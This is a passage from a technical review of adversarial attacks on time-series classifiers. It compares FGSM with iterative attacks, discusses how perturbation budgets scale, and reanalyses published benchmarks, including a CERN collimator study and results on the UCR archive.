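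The attack's settings must also change with the budget. If the step size α and the number of steps I are fixed, the attack can't perturb the input by more than I × α, so its curve goes flat beyond that budget for any model. Kurakin and colleagues kept α at 1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and raised the number of steps with the budget, to 20 steps at ε = 16.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes the random start as a way to avoid getting trapped in local extrema, points where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but not the highest in the box. The random start also helps when the gradient at the original series is exactly zero, because FGSM and BIM then never move.

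How much restarts add depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images until the loss stopped rising. The end points were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. Even so, small differences in the loss decide some predictions. On an adversarially trained digit classifier at ε = 0.3, they measured these accuracies:

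| Attack | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Because the losses were similar, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD, but later work found models on which PGD fails.

An attack can run all its steps and check only the final series, or it can check the prediction after every step and stop at the first error. Checking every step finds at least as many errors, since every X′ along the way, once clipped, lies within the budget.

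### What the attacks cost

The unit of cost is one gradient evaluation, a forward and a backward pass through the network. FGSM needs one, BIM needs I, and PGD needs up to I × R. For a whole curve the difference is larger still, because FGSM's direction doesn't depend on ε. One gradient per series serves every budget, and each further point on the curve takes only a forward pass. An iterative attack has to start again at each budget:

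| Attack | Gradients per series, one budget | Gradients per series, 20 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| BIM, 10 steps | 10 | 200 |
| PGD, 50 steps, 10 starts | up to 500 | up to 10,000 |

Early stopping saves most of this computation on fragile series, but none on series that survive the attack. *GENADA* tries to avoid it altogether by training a separate network to produce perturbations. Attacking a new series then takes a single forward pass and no gradients from the classifier.

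### Where the curves separate

FGSM uses the slope at the original series for the whole distance ε. To see the error this makes, one can add the next term of the approximation. Write s for sign(g) and H for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Then

J(X + εs) ≈ J(X) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs.

The linear term grows with ε and the curvature term with ε², so the two attacks nearly agree at small budgets and can separate at larger ones. On images, Mądry and colleagues observed that at small ε the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find adversarial examples close to those of PGD.

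A simple case shows how far apart the attacks can end up. Suppose a classifier responds only to the average level of a series, and shifting every value by δ gives the correct class a margin, its lead over the other class, of

m(δ) = 0.03 − δ + 5δ².

The classifier is wrong when the margin is negative, which happens for δ between about 0.037 and 0.163. The margin's slope at δ = 0 is −1, so FGSM shifts the series up by the full budget. An iterative attack that starts at the original series and takes steps of 0.02 stops at δ = 0.1, where the slope, −1 + 10δ, is zero.

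| Budget ε | FGSM's shift | Margin | Iterative attack's shift | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.0075 | 0.05 | −0.0075 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.020 | 0.10 | −0.020 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.0075 | 0.10 | −0.020 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.10 | −0.020 |

At a budget of 0.2, FGSM jumps over the region where the classifier is wrong and lands where the margin is as large as it was at the start. The iterative attack still succeeds. A random start changes little here, because the random numbers for a long series average out to nearly zero. The step size matters more. With α = 0.2, the iterative attack would step to 0.2, where the slope is reversed, then step back to 0 and keep alternating between the two without causing an error.

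An FGSM curve can therefore rise. If three of ten test series behave like this one and the other seven stay correctly classified under every perturbation up to 0.2, FGSM accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.7 at a budget of 0.037 and returns to 1.0 at 0.163. The true curve stays at 0.7, because a shift of 0.1 is still allowed when the budget is 0.2. Any rise in a measured curve means the attack missed perturbations that work. With FGSM, this part of the error is easy to correct by counting a series that flips at one budget as flipped at every larger one.

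Besides overshooting, FGSM can fail by moving to the wrong corner of the box, which happens when the effect of changing one value depends on another. Suppose two values of a series change by a and b, and the loss rises by 2a + 0.2b − 5ab. At the original series both slopes are positive, so FGSM raises both values. At ε = 0.1 this increases the loss by 0.17, whereas raising the first value and lowering the second would increase it by 0.23. An iterative attack with steps of 0.03 also raises both values at first, but after two steps the slope for b is negative. The attack then starts lowering the second value and reaches the better corner on the eighth step. Below a budget of 0.04, FGSM's corner is the best one.

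Smaller steps in FGSM's direction would not fix this error because the better corner lies in another direction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion have some evidence that choosing the right corner is what matters in adversarial training. They trained image networks on PGD perturbations, and then on the same kind of perturbations pushed out to the corners of the box. Accuracy under attack was 50.5% with the first method and 50.6% with the second, whereas training on FGSM's corners ended at 0%.

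### What the gap measures

At a given budget, the gap between the two curves is the share of series that only the iterative attack flips, minus the share that only FGSM flips. The gap indicates how unreliable the gradient at the original series is as a direction for a step of size ε.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define a quantity that makes this more precise. Their local linearity measure γ is the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the box:

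γ(ε, X) = the largest value of |J(X + δ) − J(X) − g·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The loss increase from FGSM falls short of the best possible increase by at most 2γ, because no perturbation in the box can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and FGSM raises it by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ. In the example with two values, γ is 0.05 at a budget of 0.1, so the limit is 0.10. The actual shortfall is 0.06.

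When FGSM raises the loss less than the iterative attack does, accuracy differs only if that shortfall changes whether the label flips. In the table of shifts, the iterative attack does better than FGSM at a budget of 0.15, but both flip the label. The accuracy gap also closes when both attacks flip nearly every label, so it tends to be widest at intermediate budgets.

For the same reason, a small gap does not mean that a model is robust. The linear classifier in the Gaussian example has no gap at any budget, yet a large enough budget brings its accuracy close to zero. The gap also does not measure how far the iterative curve lies above the true one. Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, weaken the iterative attack and narrow the gap, which can make a model look nearly linear when it is not.

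### Evidence from trained networks

The clearest measurements come from image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a normally trained network and trained it further on adversarial images. The estimated curvature of the loss around 100 test images dropped sharply, and the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD shrank from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1. They note that, paradoxically, the more robust network is in one sense easier to fool, because a simple attack does almost as well as an elaborate one.

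Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the opposite when they trained a network on FGSM examples and tracked its gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. Alignment is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. Accuracy under PGD dropped to zero, while accuracy under FGSM doubled. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

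| Network | Budget | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 4/255 | 38.0% | 0.2% | 37.8 |
| The same after adversarial fine-tuning | 4/255 | 61.0% | 56.9% | 4.1 |
| FGSM training before collapse (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 8/255 | 43.5% | 40.1% | 3.4 |
| The same after collapse | 8/255 | 86.7% | 0.0% | 86.7 |
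| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 8/255 | 56.1% | 45.8% | 10.3 |

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that such a collapsed network had developed a new decision boundary along FGSM's direction. As in the quadratic example, small FGSM steps fooled the network and full-sized ones did not. This case is extreme because the network had been trained to withstand exactly the full-sized step. Kurakin and colleagues found a milder effect in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. FGSM halved its accuracy at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then stayed at about the same level until ε = 32/255, while BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at budgets below 48/255.

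In the collapsed networks, the evidence that curvature causes the gap is strong, because researchers have intervened on the curvature. Huang and colleagues measured it as the length of the difference between the gradients at the original image and at the FGSM image. This length surged just as PGD accuracy fell, and adding a penalty on it to FGSM training made the network robust to PGD as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer and four filters, and traced it to a single filter that amplified fine-grained noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

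For normally trained networks the evidence is less direct. Many networks are piecewise linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed every linear piece on the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, and the gradients along it differed from the initial one by more than 250% on average. They concluded that this refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that networks are nearly linear around their inputs. But FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the attack is no weaker if the gradient becomes several times longer without changing direction. The 250% figure therefore probably overstates how much the changing gradient weakens the attack, and gradient alignment, which ignores length, is the more relevant measure.

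None of these studies measured curvature on a time-series classifier, but Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found BIM significantly stronger than FGSM across the UCR archive. With two classes, if BIM flips a series that FGSM does not, the gradient must change sign somewhere in the box, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone whether FGSM overshot or chose the wrong corner. Two tests that need little compute would help distinguish these cases. Forward passes at smaller steps along FGSM's direction would expose overshooting, and one extra gradient per series, at a random point in the box, would give a rough estimate of gradient alignment.

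## What does a budget of 0.1 mean for a time series?

The gap between FGSM and an iterative attack depends on the budget, so comparing gaps across datasets makes sense only if an ε of 0.1 is about equally large in each. Often it isn't, because its effective size depends on the units of the data, the distance between the classes and the length of the series. A classifier's preprocessing can also undo part of the perturbation.

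### Units

In z-normalised data, an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. In data scaled to run from −1 to 1, it is a twentieth of the range. For the five temperatures from the first example (20, 23, 21, 19 and 17 degrees), which have a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 6, the choice of scaling changes the adversary's freedom by a factor of six:

| Form of the data | What ε = 0.1 allows |
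|---|---|
| Raw degrees | 0.1 degrees |
| z-normalised | 0.2 degrees |
| Scaled to [−1, 1] | 0.3 degrees |
| Scaled to [0, 1] | 0.6 degrees |

The difference is larger for series with tall, narrow spikes. If a heart recording has a range of eight standard deviations, an ε of 0.1 on the [−1, 1] scale equals 0.4 standard deviations. Using the same ε on range-scaled recordings as on z-normalised ones therefore allows perturbations four times as large.

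The edition of the UCR archive in which a dataset appeared is only a rough guide to whether it is normalised, as the error in ECG200 shows. It is safer to compute the mean and standard deviation of every series and check that they are 0 and 1. A standard deviation of 0.995 on a series of 100 steps is fine, because it only means that the archivists divided by T − 1 and the checker divided by T. For raw data, the tester can either normalise each series before the attack or multiply ε by its standard deviation.

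Scaling the budget to each series has a drawback, because sensor noise does not shrink with the signal. Suppose an electricity meter is accurate to 0.02 kW. In a busy household whose consumption has a standard deviation of 1 kW, an ε of 0.1 allows changes of up to 0.1 kW, five times the meter's error. In an empty holiday home with a standard deviation of 0.05 kW, it allows only 0.005 kW, a quarter of the error.

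Raw recordings with several channels need a separate budget for each channel. If one channel records acceleration in multiples of gravity and another records heart rate in beats per minute, a change of 0.1 is substantial in the first and negligible in the second. Fink and colleagues make the same point about their two radiation monitors, where a single budget would have the largest effect on the channel that varies least.

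### Distances between classes

Standard deviations and ranges describe how much the data vary, but they don't show how large a change would turn a member of one class into a member of another. Risse and colleagues use this second quantity, the inter-class distance, to judge whether a budget is large. They scaled six datasets to lie between 0 and 1 and measured how far apart points of different classes are. The smallest distances in the L-infinity norm were:

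| Dataset | Content | Smallest inter-class distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | images of clothing | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour images | 0.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet | colour images | 0.27 |
| HAR | phone-sensor data on human activity | 0.26 |
| GTS | German traffic signs | 0.07 |

Turning one MNIST digit into another requires changing at least one pixel by 0.88 or more, nearly the full range from black to white. Risse and colleagues therefore consider robustness at 0.3 a reasonable expectation for MNIST but impossible for the traffic signs. They conclude that a budget has to suit the data, and note that papers on robustness rarely justify their budgets.

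Accuracy and robustness start to conflict at half the minimum distance between classes, although the full distance has been given as the threshold. If two series of different classes are 0.26 apart, the series halfway between them is within 0.13 of both. The classifier can give that midpoint only one label, so an attack with a budget of 0.13 can make it misclassify at least one of the originals. A budget of 0.1 is just below this limit for HAR but well above the limit of 0.035 for the traffic signs. However, the limit depends only on the closest pair. A classifier could misclassify one of HAR's 2,947 series with almost no loss of accuracy, so the whole distribution of distances matters more than the minimum.

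HAR is the only non-image dataset of the six, but its 561 values are statistics computed from the sensor recordings, so it is weak evidence about raw series. Anyone can run the same calculation on a UCR dataset with a nearest-neighbour search, but the result can mislead because the L-infinity norm is sensitive to timing. Two heartbeats with the same shape can be far apart just because one starts a step later. A large inter-class distance on badly aligned series therefore doesn't mean that the classes are easy to tell apart.

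### Length

In the Gaussian example, robust accuracy is Φ(√T(μ − ε)), so with μ fixed, longer series are more robust at budgets below μ. But a classifier of 24 hourly readings and a classifier of 400-step sensor traces may well have the same clean accuracy. To compare such cases, one can set μ to 2/√T, which holds clean accuracy at Φ(2), or 0.977, for every length. The formula becomes

A(ε) = Φ(2 − √T·ε).

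| Length T | Class mean μ | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Half-accuracy budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.408 | 0.934 | 0.414 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.841 | 0.203 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.101 |

The same budget lowers the 24-step classifier's accuracy by four percentage points and reduces the 400-step classifier to guessing. For the attack to be equally hard at every length, the budget would have to be proportional to 1/√T. This pattern agrees with the observation that short series in the UCR archive tend to resist attack. The pattern reverses when μ is fixed, so robustness depends not on length alone but on whether the extra steps add new evidence or spread the same amount more thinly.

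The factor √T also appears in a theory of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linear models implies that the damage from a perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the weights keep their size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that weights in neural networks usually start smaller when there are more inputs. A neuron with d inputs starts with random weights of typical size 1/√d, so that signals neither explode nor die out from layer to layer. The L1 norm of the gradient, which determines the predicted rise in loss under FGSM, is then about d × 1/√d = √d. They prove that the norm grows this way in fully connected and convolutional networks before training, almost regardless of architecture.

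Training could change this result, so they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. After training, the gradient norm still grew with √d, and the networks became more vulnerable as image size increased, while their clean accuracy stayed the same. The copies add no information, and a network could average them and be exactly as robust as before, so the extra vulnerability came from the networks, not the data. Adversarial training weakened the growth and, when strong enough, stopped it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

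Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, deny that the relationship is inherent. They suspected batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across each batch of training examples. They enlarged MNIST digits and trained small fully connected networks with and without this layer, and with and without weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The images were normalised, so the budget of 0.1 was a tenth of a standard deviation. Accuracy under BIM was:

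| Image width in pixels | Neither | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Batch normalisation does great harm at every size, but accuracy also falls with size in networks without it. Weight decay nearly stops this fall, and a simple calculation suggests why. If four copies of a pixel replace one pixel with weight w, the network can give each copy a weight of w/4. The score and the L1 norm stay the same, but the sum of squares drops to a quarter, so weight decay favours this solution. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both found that enough regularisation removes the dependence on size.

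It is uncertain how far this applies to time series. Many time-series networks contain batch normalisation, which should make them more fragile. Many also end in global average pooling, which averages each channel over all time steps. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that if all the shrinking from input to output comes from average pooling, the gradient norm of an untrained network no longer grows with d. In their trained image networks, average pooling improved robustness, but by less than the theory predicts, and the gradients grew to about ten times their initial size.

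Enlarging images also tests only one way of adding length, where the extra values are copies. When each extra time step adds new noise, as in the Gaussian formula, better training can't remove the effect. At T = 400 and ε = 0.1, the budget equals μ, at which point no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Preprocessing and the collimator study at CERN

Z-normalisation restricts which inputs can reach a classifier. Adding 0.1 to every value of (0, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) stays within a budget of 0.1, but the result has a mean of 0.1 instead of 0, so no set of temperatures could produce it. If every reading had been 0.2 degrees higher, the preprocessing would have subtracted a higher mean and passed the same five values to the classifier. An attack that stretches the series by a few per cent fails in the same way, because the preprocessing divides by the larger standard deviation.

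Fink and colleagues prove that, around any normalised window from a non-constant signal, a box of any size contains inputs that no signal can produce. The proof changes one value by less than ε, which moves the mean away from 0. They found this problem in the network that helps CERN's operators align a crystal in the Large Hadron Collider.

As the crystal rotates, one monitor beside it and another at a downstream absorber record particle losses. At the right angle, the crystal channels stray particles into the absorber, so losses usually fall at the first monitor and peak at the second. The network classifies each sliding window of this two-channel series as "channeling", "no channeling" or "partial well", a shallower trapping effect that operators don't want. Experts labelled 1,689 windows from hundreds of scans for training and testing. Before classification, the software z-normalises each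 channel of the window separately and pads the window on the left with zeros to 630 steps.

A second mismatch is that an attack on the network's direct input can alter these zeros, which correspond to no measurement. A third is that an ordinary L-infinity attack perturbs the two channels independently, although the two monitors share much of their noise.

To avoid all three problems, Fink and colleagues attack the raw signal and put the preprocessing inside the model. The attack controls three sequences of numbers between −1 and 1, one that both channels share and one for each channel. A layer in front of the network does the following:

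1. It multiplies the shared sequence by 0.10 and the channel's own sequence by 0.02, and adds them.
2. It multiplies the sum by the channel's standard deviation in that window and adds the result to the raw signal.
3. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the altered signal, normalises it, and sets the padding to zero.

Every step is differentiable, so a standard attack can use gradients from the whole pipeline. It can change each value by at most 0.12 standard deviations. Because step 2 uses the window's own standard deviation, a window with a high peak has a larger budget in physical units than a quiet one, even though the electronics are equally noisy in both.

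The test set had 296 windows, and the network's clean accuracy on it was 0.939. Fink and colleagues ran PGD from two libraries, Foolbox and ART, on the full pipeline and on simplified versions of it. They report two scores for each. The tool-reported score is the share of windows on which the attack fails according to the library's output. For the pipeline-checked score, they turn each perturbed input back into a raw signal and count the attack as successful only if the signal respects the budget and changes the deployed system's prediction.

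| What the attack works on | Library | Tool-reported | Pipeline-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Full pipeline | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their original values | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Padding open to change | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Normalised window with one budget of 0.12 (naive) | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |
| Naive, but with padding masked and the window renormalised | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |

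According to the tool's output, only 28 of the 296 windows withstood the naive attack. After the check, the count was 227. Someone who read only the output would have mistaken a moderately robust network for one with almost no robustness.

The check doesn't fully repair a badly posed attack, though. When the attack could change the padding, ART's checked score was 0.919, compared with 0.838 on the full pipeline. Because the attack made changes that the real system ignores, it missed others that would have worked. A mistake about preprocessing can therefore make a model look too fragile before the check and too robust after it.

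Even the figures for the full pipeline are upper bounds. The two libraries differ by 13 windows on the same task. If the check enforced the structured budget strictly, the score of 0.669 in the last row of the table means that valid perturbations existed for at least a third of the windows, and the main attack found them for only a fifth.

These scores measure changed predictions rather than wrong ones, so they correspond to one minus the margin curve. Clean accuracy is 93.9% and 79.4% of predictions are unchanged, so between 73.3% and 79.4% of windows have predictions that are both correct and unchanged.

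Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on PGD examples, generated afresh during training, and measured both versions at three budgets:

| Budget (shared / per channel) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

The gain grows from 4.7 percentage points at the smallest budget to 18.6 at the largest. Clean accuracy also rises, but only by one correctly classified window. The middle budget, 0.10, was derived from the monitors' noise, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy occurs between 0.10 and 0.20. Testing only at 0.20 would have made the network look much worse than the operators are likely to find it.

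Operators also watch how the predicted probabilities develop over a scan instead of acting on single windows. Because neighbouring windows share nearly all their values, a perturbation has to work in many of them at once to mislead an operator. In a trial on one recorded scan, Fink and colleagues optimised a single perturbation against windows 190 to 205. Within the usual budget, it smoothly changed the prediction from "channeling" to "partial well" across the targeted stretch. One scan can't establish how common such cases are, but it shows that errors aren't always isolated blips that an operator would dismiss.

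They describe normalising each window as standard in time-series classification, so the same mismatch could affect attacks on UCR series, which the archivists normalised in advance. The distortion is probably smaller than at CERN, since most of those series have one channel and no padding. A tester can measure it with little computation by renormalising each attacked series and classifying it again.

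### Jagged, smooth and shifted perturbations

An FGSM perturbation jumps between +ε and −ε, so it looks like an irregular square wave. How noticeable it is depends on the signal. A z-normalised sine wave with 100 steps per cycle changes by at most 0.09 from one step to the next, while FGSM at ε = 0.1 can add a jump of 0.2. On a noisy engine recording, the same jumps would not stand out from the noise.

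Iterative attacks leave traces too. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, attacked four types of network on six UCR datasets, and trained a second network, a discriminator, to recognise attacked series. They scored each attack on damage (one minus the classifier's F1 score) and on concealment (one minus the discriminator's F1 score):

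| Attack | Damage | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Smooth gradient method | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| BIM that also tries to fool the discriminator | 0.744 | 0.878 |

The last attack's concealment score is inflated because the discriminator that guides the attack is also used to score it. In the formula Sokerin and colleagues give for BIM, ε is the size of one step and nothing clips the total, so 40 steps of 0.03 could move a value by as much as 1.2. BIM's low score therefore doesn't show that a perturbation of 0.1 is easy to detect.

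The smooth gradient method, in the second row, penalises differences between the changes at neighbouring time steps. This rules out square waves and makes the attack less damaging, by an amount that depends on what the classifier relies on. In the Gaussian example, the worst perturbation is a constant shift, which is perfectly smooth, so a smoothness limit would leave the robustness curve unchanged. If a classifier's weights alternated in sign from step to step, the worst perturbation would alternate too. The effects of a smooth perturbation would largely cancel out, and accuracy would stay close to its clean value.

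Trained networks seem to be closer to the second case. In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) instead penalized the slow, low-frequency part of perturbations. Across the 128 UCR datasets and five networks, the attack succeeded slightly more often with the penalty than without it, and the average L2 size of a successful perturbation fell by 30% to 44%, depending on the network. They infer that the networks depend more on local detail than on the overall course of a series. Since they measured L2 size, the result doesn't show how much the L-infinity flipping distance would change.

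Defences that target fine detail gave some further support. When Li and colleagues ran the same attack on an Inception network, smoothing the inputs lowered the success rate from 73.8% to 69.8%, and adding white noise lowered it to 66.7%. The noise also lowered clean accuracy for some networks.

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* tests the frequency limit more cleanly. Its attack splits the perturbation into cosine waves, deletes the slowest quarter, and rescales the rest. On an ECG dataset, adding this filter cut the low-frequency part of the perturbation by more than half, while the success rate stayed at about 82.5%. Forbidding slow changes therefore hardly weakens an attack, whereas the results for the smooth gradient method suggest that forbidding fast changes weakens it considerably.

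Researchers disagree about which kind of perturbation is harder to see. The same paper argues that level shifts are easy to notice and fast oscillation looks like noise. Advocates of smooth attacks argue that a jagged pattern reveals the attack. Both sides rely on distance measures, discriminators and example plots, and neither has tested human viewers. Each could be right for different signals, since slow drift is normal in a heart recording when the patient breathes or moves, and fast fluctuation is normal in a sensor with noisy electronics.

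Time-warping distances address another weakness of the box, which can exclude a series that is only slightly delayed. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches each value of one series to one or more values of another, in order, and finds the matching with the smallest total difference. The five-point series (0, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) and its copy delayed by one step differ by a total of 4.5 when compared step by step. Their DTW distance is only 1, all of it from the original's last value, which the delay pushed off the end of the copy.

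An adversary with a DTW budget can delay and stretch the signal as well as change its values. DTW considers many ways to match two series, including step by step, so the DTW distance is never larger than the sum of the absolute changes. Every perturbation in an L-infinity box of size ε therefore fits within a DTW budget of T × ε. Robust accuracy under that DTW budget is no higher than under the box, and may be much lower if the classifier is sensitive to timing.

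### The case for keeping the L-infinity norm

The best argument for the plain L-infinity box is that it also contains more restricted kinds of perturbation. A smooth perturbation, or one made only of fast oscillations, is still inside the box as long as no value moves by more than ε. An adversary restricted to such perturbations has fewer options, so the true L-infinity curve is a lower bound on accuracy against it. A model that passes the L-infinity test therefore needs no separate test for each definition of a realistic perturbation. Risse and colleagues argue more modestly, from the intuition that models should at least withstand L-infinity perturbations.

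The guarantee applies to the true curve, which an attack can only overestimate. The guarantee also doesn't cover delays and stretches, which mostly fall outside the box, so a classifier for signals with uncertain timing needs a separate test for them.

The box is also easier to connect to a sensor's data sheet than a smoothness penalty is. Fink and colleagues model electronic noise as independent Gaussian errors and set the budget to a multiple of their standard deviation. The right multiple depends on the length of the series, because a longer series is more likely to contain an error that exceeds the budget, and one such error puts the whole series outside the box. For a channel of 630 steps, a budget of three standard deviations contains all the errors only 18% of the time, while a budget of four contains them 96% of the time.

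## How much more damage does iteration do on real time series?

In a 2019 test at a budget of 0.1, an iterative attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points more than FGSM did, averaged over 85 datasets. In later tests of other networks, the difference was sometimes less than one point and once more than 90, and in a few cases the iterative attack did less damage than FGSM.

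### The 2019 benchmark

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a ResNet on each of the 85 datasets in the 2015 edition of the UCR archive. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Theirs had nine convolutional layers followed by global average pooling, and was about as accurate as the best method then known, an ensemble of 35 classifiers. Both attacks had a budget of 0.1, and BIM otherwise used the default settings of CleverHans, a library of attack code.

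The paper reports average accuracy reductions of 43.2% for FGSM and 56.89% for BIM. These are percentage points rather than shares of the clean accuracy, as shown by the accuracies for each dataset that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published with their code. Those accuracies average 83.2% without an attack, 40.0% under FGSM and 27.3% under BIM, so the reductions are 43.3 and 55.9 percentage points, or 52% and 67% of the clean accuracy. The printed 56.89 is probably a misprint for 55.89.

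BIM was stronger than FGSM on 77 of the 85 datasets, tied on four and weaker on four. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the two attacks by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones, gave a p-value of at most 10⁻¹⁵. The true p-value is probably larger, because the test assumes the datasets are independent and ten of them contain the same kind of finger-bone outlines. The direction of the difference is still clear from the number of datasets on which BIM was stronger.

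The average hides a wide spread. Iteration cost the network less than 5 additional points on 32 datasets and at least 20 on 18 others, with a median of 10.3:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | Additional drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wafer (chip production sensors) | 99.8% | 86.6% | 7.3% | 79.3 |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 93.5% | 76.1% | 36.4% | 39.7 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 91.8% | 33.9% | 21.6% | 12.3 |
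| Adiac (outlines of algae) | 83.1% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |
| Ham (meat spectra) | 80.0% | 21.0% | 20.0% | 1.0 |
| ItalyPowerDemand (electricity use) | 95.9% | 92.5% | 91.6% | 0.9 |

The small gaps at the bottom have opposite causes. On Adiac, FGSM had already flipped nearly every prediction, while on ItalyPowerDemand neither attack had much effect. Someone who ran only FGSM on wafer would have concluded that the network was robust at this budget, but BIM could make it fail on more than 90% of the series.

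### Why the published accuracies are too high

The paper's text gives Ham as an example of BIM's strength, with accuracy falling from 80% to 21%. In the published table, 21.0% is the accuracy under FGSM, and the accuracy under BIM is 20.0%, which still overstates the network's robustness.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked without the test labels, so each attack pushed a series away from whatever class the network had predicted. This could correct a wrong prediction, and on Ham, which has only two classes, flipping a wrong prediction always corrects it. If BIM flipped every prediction in the test set, accuracy would go from 80% to exactly 20%, as the 80% of series that were classified correctly became wrong and the other 20% became right. Robust accuracy would then be zero, because no series would be classified correctly under every allowed perturbation.

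The same thing seems to have happened on six more two-class datasets (BeetleFly, Herring, MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect, Strawberry, Wine and yoga), where the clean accuracy and the accuracy under BIM also add up to 100%. On DiatomSizeReduction, where the overfitted network had a clean accuracy of only 30.1%, accuracy rose to 46.7% under FGSM and 34.6% under BIM.

Robust accuracy counts these initial mistakes as errors. They averaged 16.8%, so the published averages are too high by at most that much. Average robust accuracy is therefore between 10.5% and 27.3% under BIM, and between 23.2% and 40.0% under FGSM. The correction would probably widen the gap, because the attack that flips more predictions also corrects more mistakes. The correction may also explain why BIM looked weaker on four datasets. All four contain finger-bone outlines, the network initially misclassified at least 20% of the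 series in each, and the two attacks differ by less than three points.

### Which datasets resisted, and what transferred

Three of the archive's simulated datasets, CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control, were among the six hardest to attack. Accuracy on them under BIM stayed between 84.8% and 96.7%. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people designed these classes to look different, so an imperceptible change is not enough to turn one into another. They also found short series harder to attack. Their main example is ItalyPowerDemand, whose series are the shortest in the archive at 24 steps.

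Length may partly explain the first observation too, since the three resistant simulated datasets have series of only 60 to 128 steps. MALLAT and ShapeletSim are also simulated, but their series have 1,024 and 500 steps, and accuracy on them fell to 4.6% and 36.1%. Short series are not always resistant, however, as BIM reduced the network's accuracy on TwoLeadECG, which has series of 82 steps, from 100% to 0.4%.

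The researchers also tested the perturbed series on a second convolutional network without shortcut connections, which neither attack had access to. Its accuracy fell by 38.2 points with the FGSM series and 42.8 points with the BIM series. FGSM kept most of its effect, but the advantage of iteration shrank from 12.6 points on the attacked network to 4.6. One likely reason is that the extra steps exploit details of the loss that are specific to the attacked network. An attacker who has to use a substitute model therefore gains less from iteration than the white-box results suggest.

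### Newer convolutional networks at the same budget

Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, attacked two convolutional networks with perturbations of up to 0.1. The paper tested InceptionTime, which applies filters of several lengths in parallel, on all 128 datasets of the 2018 archive, and ResNet18, a deeper relative of the 2019 network, on two datasets from each category.

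Han trained each network normally and with several defences. One defence was adversarial training on series perturbed by 40-step PGD. Another was an ensemble that averages the outputs of six copies of the network. One copy receives the original series, and a preprocessing layer alters the series for the other five by adding noise, setting points or segments to zero, or smoothing.

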